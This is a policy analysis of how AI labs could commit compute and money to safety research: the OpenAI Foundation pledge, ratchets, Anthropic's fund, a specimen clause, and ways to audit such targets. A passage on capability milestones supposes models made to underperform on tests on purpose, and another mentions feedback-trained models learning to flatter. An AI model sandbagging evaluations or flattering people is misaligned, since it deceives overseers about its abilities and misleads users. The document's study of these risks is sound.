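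The $25 billion pledge is a fixed sum, but the endowment behind it grows with the company, as a percentage would. By September 2026 the foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain. The pledge was 19 percent of the stake when OpenAI announced it and about 12.5 percent by then, although the two valuations may not count the same rights to shares. The foundation will also receive more equity if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, Neowin reports. A crash would shrink the endowment and could make the pledge hard to pay.

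The foundation has spent little of its $25 billion pledge so far. It awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025, according to a tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). In March 2026 Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in four programs, two of which fall outside the pledge. At that pace the pledge would take more than 25 years to pay, though the foundation says it is still building up.

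The share for safety research is smaller still. "AI Model Safety", which covers independent testing and basic research, is one of the resilience program's three starting areas, along with biosecurity and the effects of AI on children. The foundation hasn't published the split, but if it divided the $1 billion evenly among its programs and then divided the resilience program's share evenly among those areas, model safety would get about $83 million. That would be more than Nvidia's $50 million a year for British researchers and less than one day of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026.

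A payout rule would supply the missing timetable. American private foundations generally have to give away about 5 percent of their investment assets each year or pay a tax, according to JawaPos. The OpenAI Foundation isn't a private foundation, so the rule doesn't apply to it. If it did, 5 percent of $200 billion would be $10 billion a year, enough to pay the whole pledge in two and a half years.

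A payout rule doesn't determine who benefits. Elon Musk's private foundation had about $16 billion in 2025 and gave away roughly $400 million, or 2.5 percent of its assets, mostly to another nonprofit that Musk founded (Tronco, *Elon Musk's $16 billion foundation gave away $400 million in 2025*, 2026). A foundation may make up a shortfall the following year. OpenAI could face a similar complaint if its foundation paid for work that the company would otherwise have funded. Not For Private Gain already raises this worry about a workforce program that the foundation supports.

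### Which features seem to help

The table sets out whether each commitment included an amount, what it depended on and what became of it.

| Commitment | Amount | What it depended on | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment promise | 20 percent of compute secured by July 2023 | A website post, a team and a research problem | OpenAI closed the team and reworded the promise |
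| OpenAI's Mission Alignment team | None public | The company's organization chart | Closed in February 2026 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness team | None public | The organization chart and a voluntary policy | Duties reportedly split up; OpenAI denies disbanding it |
| Safety and Security Committee's power to halt releases | None | Agreements with two states | Still in force; two formal requests for delay |
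| Company's support for the nonprofit | Whatever it reasonably requires | A contract | Contract unpublished |
| OpenAI Foundation's pledge | $25 billion, no deadline | The foundation's shares | At least $1 billion planned in the first year, partly for other purposes |
| xAI | None known | Nothing known | SpaceX bought the company |
| Anthropic's pause pledge | None; a condition | The company's own policy | Dropped in February 2026 |

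Naming a successor seems to help a commitment survive. Under the memorandum, only the mission counts in safety decisions, and this rule covers the committee "or any successor committee", so OpenAI can't escape it by replacing the committee. The 20 percent promise named no successor, so after Superalignment closed, no particular team could claim the compute.

A commitment is also more likely to survive if someone outside the company can enforce it. Anthropic could drop its pause pledge on its own, while OpenAI needs California's consent to end the memorandum. The attorneys general had this leverage because OpenAI was a charity that wanted to restructure, and most labs will never need such permission. A lab without a nonprofit could sign a contract with a university or government that has the money and the will to sue.

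An endowment is the hardest form of funding to take back once it has been transferred. OpenAI can close a safety team or rewrite a policy without reducing the foundation's shares. But safety researchers don't own those shares, and nearly all the people who decide how to use them also direct the company.

All three features could protect any of the forms, and the cases give little evidence of which form survives best. Six of the eight come from a single company. Only two included a definite amount, and both were fixed sums, so no real percentage or run-linked target has yet publicly gone through a reorganization. The claim that a percentage is the most exposed to mergers and partnerships therefore rests on the arithmetic of the invented lab. The restructuring agreements, which look like the strongest protection, are barely a year old.

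## How could a lab meet a target on paper only, and who could check?

Even a target protected by a contract depends on figures that the lab compiles itself. A lab that wants credit for safety spending without doing more safety work can count other work as safety, shrink the total on which the percentage is based, delay the spending, give its safety team poor chips, or charge the team too much for good ones. Most of the examples here use invented figures because labs don't publish the records needed for real ones. The table shows which forms of target each method works against.

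| Trick | Percentage target | Fixed-sum target | Run-linked target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabeling | Covers a roughly constant part of the target | Can cover all of it once the lab has grown | Depends on how fast training runs grow |
| Moving compute to a partner | Lowers the amount due | No effect | Lowers it only if the partner does some of the training |
| Back-loading | Works if the period lasts several years | Works, and gets cheaper with growth | Hard if the work is due before release |
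| Supplying old chips | Works if the target counts chips or chip-hours | Works in the same case, and best with chips the lab already holds | Works if the target counts chip-hours |
| Pricing internal compute high | Works if the lab prices the base lower | Works if the sum is in dollars | Works if the lab prices the run lower |

### Relabeling gets easier with growth

The invented lab has 100 units of compute. Its safety team uses 3, and another 6 go to filters, refusal training and monitoring, which the lab has commercial reasons to do anyway. Suppose the lab's compute doubles, those 6 units grow to 12, and the lab closes its safety team. If it relabels the 12 units as safety spending, it meets a fixed target of 10 units. A target of 10 percent of all compute would now be 20 units, so the lab would still be 8 units short.

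An auditor can't establish what a lab would have done without a target, but can make the lab recalculate last year's figure whenever it widens its definition of safety work. If the lab starts counting filters it already had, for example, both years' totals rise and the apparent improvement disappears. This only works if the lab kept records of each category from the start, which is a reason to ask labs for a breakdown before anyone sets a target.

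### Tricks that depend on the form

A percentage target, unlike a fixed sum, rewards a lab for having a small base. If the invented lab handed its customers over to a partner, its obligation under a target of 10 percent of all compute would fall by almost half. Under a target based on research compute, a lab could instead let an outside company buy access to its model, use it to generate training data, and sell the data back. The AI Futures Project warns that external deployment could help a lab's own research in this way. If the invented lab moved 10 units of data generation to such a company, its research compute would fall from 45 units to 35, and a 10 percent target would fall from 4.5 units to 3.5. The share of compute that appears to serve customers would rise from 45 to 55 percent, which would also help the lab meet a minimum for customers. The group proposes that labs agree not to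 buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on customers' data.

A lab can put off its safety spending until the last year of any target that covers several years, but this is far easier under a fixed sum. If a lab's compute triples every year, from 100 units to 2,700 in the fourth year, it has 4,000 units in all. A fixed sum of 10 units a year comes to 40, which the lab could provide in the last year with 1.5 percent of that year's compute. A target of 10 percent of the four-year total comes to 400 units, or 15 percent of the last year's compute, which is harder to provide at short notice. Even so, the lab would have withheld 130 units from its safety researchers during the first three years, which is 10 percent of its compute in that period. In that time it could also close the team, redefine the work or drop the promise.

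A lab can meet a target that counts chips by giving its safety team the oldest ones. Suppose a lab has 20 old chips and 80 new ones that are three times as fast. If the safety team gets all the old ones, it has 20 percent of the chips but less than 8 percent of the computing capacity. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly got the company's oldest hardware. The problem is worst when the target is a fixed number of chips the lab already holds, because those chips age while the lab buys better ones.

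Targets in dollars raise a different problem, because someone has to price the compute that one part of a company supplies to another. If a lab pays $2 per chip-hour and charges its safety team $4, a fixed sum of $50 million buys 12.5 million chip-hours instead of 25 million. Overcharging inflates a percentage only if the lab prices safety compute and the base differently. For example, a lab that uses 500 million chip-hours at $2 has a bill of $1 billion. If safety gets 25 million of those hours, its true share is 5 percent, but the lab can report 10 percent by booking them at $4 each.

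The gap could be much wider at a lab with high margins. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly seven times what it spent on compute for paying customers. A lab with similar margins could value its safety compute at the revenue it could have earned by selling it, which would make 1.5 percent of the compute bill look like 10 percent. A target that allows donated compute should also specify how to value it, since the same pricing question arises.

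### Training on human feedback

A lab could meet a target on paper by relabeling capability research as safety research. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two, and thinks a regulator would struggle to tell them apart because the company knows much more about its own work.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known contested example. People compare a model's answers and choose the better ones, and the lab trains a second model to predict those choices. The first model then learns to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Jan Leike, Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and other researchers published an influential version in 2017 as a way to teach AI systems goals that people can recognize but can't easily write down. OpenAI later applied the method to its language models and reported in 2022 that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter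 model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

People can argue that training models on human feedback is safety work, since it came out of safety research and makes models follow instructions and refuse some dangerous requests. But a lab that wants to sell a chatbot has to do this training anyway. The training can also create faults, since a model that learns from people's approval may learn to flatter them. And because it depends on people being able to tell which answer is better, it is a poor basis for supervising systems smarter than they are.

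Both sides have their facts right, so more information wouldn't help an auditor settle the matter. Suppose that human feedback takes 3 of the 10 units in the invented lab's final training run, and that 1 of those 3 teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. The safety team uses another 3 units, so the lab could report 3 percent of its compute as safety work if it counts no human feedback, 4 percent if it counts only the training in refusals, or 6 percent if it counts all the human feedback. In estimating that safety takes 6 percent of its research compute, Anthropic classified work as capability when it advanced both equally, and such a rule might exclude most human feedback. But if a strict rule gives a lab no credit for safety research that also improves its products, the lab has less reason to do the kind of safety research it is most likely to use.

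### Publishing whatever runs on safety compute

The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the work they do with their required safety compute, so that it matters less whether they label that work correctly. A lab that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would mainly have to check that the lab had published the work, and outsiders could spot the worst violations.

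By default, the lab would publish all its code and the results of every job. The regulator could approve exceptions in advance, such as for code that would reveal a model's architecture. Safety researchers could also ask the auditors to let them withhold more, case by case. The auditors would see the complete records and have instructions to make sure the lab still published any progress on capabilities.

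The rule could make the research worse, because a lab may not want to use its newest production code and algorithms in experiments that it has to publish. Its safety researchers could then end up studying systems that differ from the ones the lab uses. The group accepts that stricter publication rules make the minimum easier to enforce but the research less relevant, and is unsure where to draw the line. It would start with a small minimum partly to find out.

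Some safety results are also dangerous to publish. A detailed test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon might itself help them build one, and a full description of a lab's filters would help people get around them. The rule would need exceptions for both, and a lab could use either exception to hide other work. The proposal also sets no deadline for publishing, and a lab that published a capability insight a year late would keep much of its advantage.

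Publishing results doesn't show that the compute was useful. A lab could fill its quota by running an experiment for ten times as long as necessary. Readers might notice the waste if they knew how much compute each result took, but papers often leave that out. If labs had to report the chip-hours, chip type and dates with each result, padding would be easier to spot. Readers could also see whether a lab had used old chips or left most of its compute use until late in the target period.

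### Who can see the records

Cloud companies' bills already show how many hours a lab rented, on which chips, when and at what price. If a lab ran its safety work from a separate cloud account, the bill for that account would expose old chips, back-loading and inflated internal prices without anyone having to read the research. It couldn't expose relabeling, because the cloud company doesn't know what the work is for.

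Cloud providers can tell training from inference, so their records would also help to check a target set as a percentage of research compute. But the records wouldn't fully separate research from customer use, because research also involves inference. Researchers study a finished model by running it, and much of the data generation for training is inference too. Gan cites work by Shavit (2023) on monitoring chips to verify rules about large training runs. That approach would better suit a target linked to training runs.

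Large labs also rent computing power from several companies, so no single provider sees the total, and no outside provider would hold records for the data centers Anthropic plans to set up itself. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic as well as supplying it, so they have little reason to embarrass it.

Company accounts can confirm the base for a percentage target. Anthropic's registration statement gives its total compute spending but doesn't list safety separately. If a lab included its safety share in such a filing, investors could hold it to the figure. Labs that don't sell shares to the public generally don't have to publish such detailed accounts.

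Auditors inside the company could see the most. The AI Futures Project wants them to have the access of privileged employees, which the testing organization METR has already had in some form at Anthropic. AI systems could do some of the reading without carrying secrets away, because a lab can shut down a copy and wipe its memory afterwards. The group also lists technical methods, such as cryptographic proofs about which software ran and taps on a data center's network. These could show which job used which chips, but someone would still have to decide whether the job was safety research. For rules within one country, the group thinks embedded auditors and government enforcement should be enough.

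So far, only employees have told the public how much compute a safety team received, and those at OpenAI did so anonymously. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviewing whistleblowers and protecting them legally might be enough to verify how much compute serves customers, if the penalties for cheating were harsh. Whistleblowers should be most useful against tricks that many people notice, such as refused requests for compute or slow chips, but few people besides accountants would know what price the lab uses for its internal compute.

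Pressure from employers can weaken this check. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, found that Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable but that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

### What the accord and the state laws would reveal

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page with four layers of checks. A company is to control and monitor its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of the results. None of the four layers sets an amount of compute or money for safety. The auditor would assess whether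 the controls work, so a lab could pass whether it spent 1 percent or 20 percent of its compute on safety.

The accord is voluntary and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards, and could in principle use those meetings to define safety compute. But Crowell & Moring warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A common safety percentage might draw the same objection, because competitors would be agreeing on how to use their capacity.

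California's and New York's laws would reveal more about a lab's procedures than about its resources. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists the usual requirements of such laws as transparency reports, documentation for each model, risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reports. These documents could show which dangers a lab tests for, but not how many chip-hours the tests used. Neither law requires the annual independent audit that Illinois adopted in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

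The Illinois audit comes closer to what a spending target needs. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to publish a safety framework from 2028, comply with it, and hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor may see unredacted material but can't have a financial interest in the developer or a fee that depends on the findings. The framework has to cover ten topics, from dangerous capabilities to internal use of models, but none of them concerns compute or spending.

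A lab could still voluntarily put a target into its framework. If it promised 5 percent of its compute to safety, it would probably have to keep that promise, the auditor would have to check it, and a materially misleading statement about compliance would break the law unless the lab had made it reasonably and in good faith. This seems to be the most direct way to make a safety percentage auditable under rules now in force in the United States. But the lab could later lower the figure if it published the change and a justification within 30 days, and the risk of penalties would discourage it from setting a target in the framework at all.

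The public might not learn the result of an audit, because the developer publishes the auditor's report and may redact trade secrets, which could easily include how it divides its chips. The copies that state officials receive can have the same redactions. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, so readers would at least know that a figure existed.

Illinois also protects employees who report violations of the act in good faith, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The act sets no minimum for compute, so an employee who revealed that the safety team was short of chips might not be reporting a violation unless the lab had put a target in its framework. The act provides an internal reporting process only for staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents, which could exclude an accountant who knows what the safety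 team pays per chip-hour.

More auditors may gain access to labs. Crowell & Moring reports that California has passed laws creating a process for validating AI auditors, and that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that includes independent evaluation. These auditors could count compute if a law or contract required it.

### Counting what labs publish

Outsiders without access to a lab's records can count its publications. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, published up to 2025. He had an AI model estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. He then classed each title as safety or not and fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

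The safety share of publications was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. The fall surprised Finke because Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. He suggests that Anthropic's research may not have changed and that the teams building products such as Claude Code had just become more vocal.

Suppose a lab has 100 research projects of equal size, 6 of them on safety. If it publishes all 6 and only 10 of the others, safety makes up 38 percent of its publications. If it publishes 30 of the others the next year, the safety share drops to 17 percent, although its research is the same. A publication rule for safety compute would instead raise the share, even at a lab that did no additional safety research.

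Readers of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found further problems. The count missed safety posts that Anthropic publishes only on a separate alignment blog, which may account for part of the apparent fall. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to language models, which makes its safety share look smaller than that of a lab without such work. The most serious objection was that labs rarely publish research that improves their best models. One reader concluded that only private data could show what fraction of the work on those models concerns safety.

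Finke acknowledged that the analysis's biggest fault is counting a blog post and a paper as equal units. The titles also don't show how much compute the work used. A safety paper might have used a few hundred chip-hours or several million, so the study can't test a compute target even for work that labs publish.

Finke recommends the Future of Life Institute's index as a much better measure. It relies on public documents, answers to a company survey and the judgment of seven experts, and it covers far more than publications. But none of the 37 indicators in the summer 2026 edition is a share of compute or money. The closest are grades for technical safety research and for support of outside researchers. Five of the nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, answered the survey. Adding a question about safety compute, with a fixed definition and a breakdown by type of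 work, would take the institute almost no effort and would give outsiders figures they could compare between editions.

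## Can the forms be combined?

A lab can combine a percentage with a fixed sum by promising to spend whichever is larger. The percentage raises safety spending as the lab grows, and the fixed sum sets a floor that protects safety researchers if the lab shrinks. Suppose the invented lab uses 100 units of compute a year and spends 5 of them on safety. Over the next two years, its compute may quadruple each year, double each year, or fall by half in total.

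| Compute after two years | 5 percent share | Fixed 5 units | Larger of the two | Larger of the two, as a share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 80 | 5 | 80 | 5% |
| 400 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 5% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 10% |

The floor requires nothing extra from the lab while the lab is growing, so executives may find it easy to accept in good times. It makes a difference only in the last row, where safety researchers keep twice as much compute as the percentage alone would give them. Like any fixed sum, the floor will probably survive a downturn only if a contract or an outside fund backs it.

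A floor also becomes outdated as the lab grows. If the lab grows to 1,600 units and then shrinks to 400, the amount the percentage requires drops from 80 units to 20, and the floor of 5 never applies.

### Raising the floor

A ratchet fixes this by raising the floor as the lab grows and never lowering it. Holding the floor at its highest past amount is too strict, because the lab could end up owing most of its compute to safety if it later shrank. The table compares this strict version, after a peak of 1,600 units, with one that sets the floor at half the peak amount, capped at 15 percent of the lab's compute.

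| Compute after the fall | 5 percent or 5 units, whichever is larger | Floor at the full peak amount | Floor at half the peak amount, up to 15 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 40 | 80 (10%) | 40 (5%) |
| 400 | 20 | 80 (20%) | 40 (10%) |
| 100 | 5 | 80 (80%) | 15 (15%) |

With the milder ratchet, safety compute still falls from 80 units to 15 in the worst case, but the team loses its chips more slowly, so it can finish some of its experiments.

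### Naming the base and averaging it

The percentage needs a named base, ideally all compute that runs the lab's models or research, whoever owns the chips. The lab then can't lower the amount by moving customers to a partner, and shifting compute from research to inference doesn't change it. A run-linked ratio can also set aside part of the percentage for each new model. If the lab's final run takes 10 units, a ratio of 0.1 would reserve 1 of the 5 safety units for studying the new model and leave 4 for research that isn't tied to a single model.

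Averaging over several quarters keeps one unusual week or month from deciding whether the lab has met its target, but the result depends on what the lab averages. It could owe safety research 5 percent of its average compute over the last four quarters, including the current one. If compute doubles every six months, that average is only 64 percent of the current level, so safety researchers get 3.2 percent of what the lab now uses. If compute halves every six months, they get about 9 percent, which softens the fall in safety compute.

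The lab could instead compare its total safety compute over four quarters with all the compute it used in those quarters. This removes the lag, but the lab could give safety researchers nothing for three quarters and then 12.8 percent of its compute in the fourth. If it had to give them at least 3 percent every quarter, it would need to give them at most 8.1 percent in the fourth to meet the target.

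### Carrying over what the lab didn't spend

Research needs compute in bursts. A team may spend months designing an experiment and then want thousands of chips at once. If unused compute expires at the end of the year, the team has a reason to run pointless jobs to use up its quota. Allowing carry-over removes that incentive, but chip-hours can't be stored, so the team carries over a claim on later compute.

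Suppose the lab owes 5 of its 100 units, provides 3, and then quadruples its compute to 400 units. A claim for the missing 2 units would take 0.5 percent of the next year's compute instead of 2 percent of this year's, so the lab gains by delaying. A claim for the missing 2 percentage points would take 8 units. Counting shortfalls in percentage points therefore removes most of the reward for waiting, although the researchers still lose a year, and early research is worth the most in Gan's model. The rules could also require the lab to give any claim older than a year to outside researchers.

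Early extra spending raises the opposite question. If the lab provides 7 units this year and may deduct 2 percentage points next year, it saves 8 units later in return for spending 2 extra units now. That seems too generous unless early research is worth about four times as much per unit as later research.

### Changing the share at a capability milestone

None of these parts depends on how dangerous the lab's models are. The AI Futures Project would have the government measure the abilities of each company's best models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the minimum shares accordingly. It suggests a single measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and would ideally add private tests that companies can't prepare for.

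A company might make its models underperform on purpose to avoid a higher share. The group thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the models further on the tested tasks and having AI systems review the company's research for signs that it trained them to underperform.

A company can also delay a required increase by testing late. If the safety share jumps from 5 to 25 percent at one score, a company with 400 units a year would owe 100 units instead of 20, so each month of delay saves it almost 7. If the share rises by 5 points at a time, a month's delay saves less than 2. It is also debatable whether the share should rise as AI improves, since Gan's best schedules lower it.

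### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced a ratchet on 18 October 2026. Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the company will commit 5 percent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approve. The board may then add 2 percent of the shares for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above an undisclosed baseline.

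The fund is for public benefit, not safety research. It could, for example, donate to nonprofits, pay particular groups of people or help with AI's effects on workers. According to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*, Anthropic keeps its safety and interpretability research inside the business because it believes the work has commercial value as well as public benefits. The fund is useful here only as an example of how to write a ratchet.

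WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) reports that the listing valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion. At that value, 5 percent of the company would be worth about $75 billion, three times the OpenAI Foundation's pledge. According to Hürriyet Daily News, Anthropic puts the total for the public good at roughly 20 percent of its shares, including the founders' promise to donate 80 percent of their wealth and a program that matches employees' gifts of shares.

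However, the announcement leaves open how to count the steps. Let v be the company's value as a multiple of the baseline. If each step starts from the last one, the value has to grow by half again each time, and the number of steps is

n = log(v) ÷ log(1.5)

rounded down. If every step is half of the original baseline, the number is

n = (v − 1) ÷ 0.5

rounded down. In both cases the fund's share is 5 + 2n percent, assuming that the board approves every step.

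| Value compared with the baseline | Share if steps compound | Share if steps count from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7% | 7% |
| 2 times | 7% | 9% |
| 3 times | 9% | 13% |
| 5 times | 11% | 21% |
| 10 times | 15% | 41% |

If the value triples, the fund has 9 percent on one reading and 13 percent on the other. With a baseline of $1.5 trillion, the difference would be worth $180 billion. Anthropic probably means compounding steps, because few investors would accept a rule that could give the fund 41 percent of the company. But Business Today notes that the company hasn't explained how it will calculate the milestones or whether the stake has a ceiling.

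The result also depends on the baseline. If Anthropic sets it at $1 trillion, the company already reached the first step when it listed, and the fund could get 7 percent. If Anthropic sets it at $1.5 trillion, the company's value has to rise to $2.25 trillion to reach that step. A brief peak in the share price might count unless the company averages the value over several quarters. Such swings are realistic, since the Nasdaq index fell more than 11 percent between early October and the listing. "Value" could mean either the price of a share or the value of the whole company, which rises when the company sells new shares for cash.

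This ratchet keeps the fund's percentage from falling, but not the value of its shares. If the company's value triples and then returns to the baseline, the fund could keep its 9 percent, but those shares would be worth a third of their peak value.

The rule is weak because "may" leaves the decision to the company. The National quotes Anthropic's own wording as "the larger the share of the company that can be dedicated" to the public good. This discretion is a little more credible than at most companies, because under Anthropic's registration statement a trust of financially disinterested trustees has the power to elect most of the directors. But Anthropic will wholly own the fund, whereas the OpenAI Foundation is a separate body that can appoint and remove OpenAI's directors.

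The result of the stockholder vote and the valuation thresholds do not seem to have been public when the shares began trading on 19 November. Anthropic's seven founders may be able to approve the fund by themselves. They control a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, which would be enough if the fund is such a matter and the vote comes after the listing.

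### A specimen clause

A safety compute clause can avoid these gaps by making every step automatic and spelling out the arithmetic. The following example is for the invented lab. One unit is 10 million chip-hours, so about 114,000 chips provide 100 units in a year.

> The Company will use at least 5 percent of its compute for safety research in each calendar year, and at least 3 percent in each quarter. Compute means all chip-hours that run the Company's models or research, whoever owns the chips. Safety research means experiments meant to find, explain or reduce dangerous behavior in AI models, whose results the Company publishes within six months. Filters on customers' traffic and the training of products do not count. The yearly amount will be at least 50 million chip-hours, and at least half of the most that the percentage has required in any earlier year, up to 15 percent of the year's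 compute. The Company will add any shortfall, in percentage points, to the next year's share. The yearly share rises to 10 percent from the quarter after an independent auditor finds that a model, released or not, can do all the work of the Company's software engineers. The head of safety research, or any successor, will assign the chip-hours, on the same mix of chips as other research. The auditor will have access to the Company's job records and will publish the result within 90 days of the end of the year.

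The clause specifies what counts toward the target, the base and when the lab measures it, the period covered, who receives the compute, and who checks compliance. In the three cases at the start of this section, it requires 80, 20 and 5 units. It also prevents some ways of evading simpler targets, such as supplying old chips or leaving the whole amount until the last quarter.

It is complicated, though, because it contains eight numbers, and no evidence shows that 3 percent a quarter is better than 2, or that the limit should be 15 percent instead of 20. Each number gives the company something to bargain over. The parts can also conflict. If the lab has reached the 15 percent limit and still owes 2 percentage points from the year before, the clause doesn't specify whether it has to provide 15 percent or 17.

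Few people would campaign for such a clause. "A third for safety" is a simpler slogan, and a 5 percent share sounds unambitious beside OpenAI's 20 percent, even though it would probably have come to more chips by the end of 2025. But people would repeat the specimen clause more accurately than they did OpenAI's promise, because the short version, "5 percent of our compute", is correct in any year when the lab is growing and has not reached the milestone.

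The definitions leave the most room for dispute. When an experiment also makes models more capable, the auditor would have to decide what the company meant it to do. A test too dangerous to publish would earn no credit, which could discourage a lab from studying biological weapons. The milestone is also hard to judge. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and a company could argue for years about whether the remaining work is part of a software engineer's job.

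The company and the auditor can manage some of this by agreeing in advance on worked examples and on someone to settle disagreements. A company that won't sign the whole clause might still promise 5 percent of each year's compute or 50 million chip-hours, whichever is larger, and leave the other parts for later.
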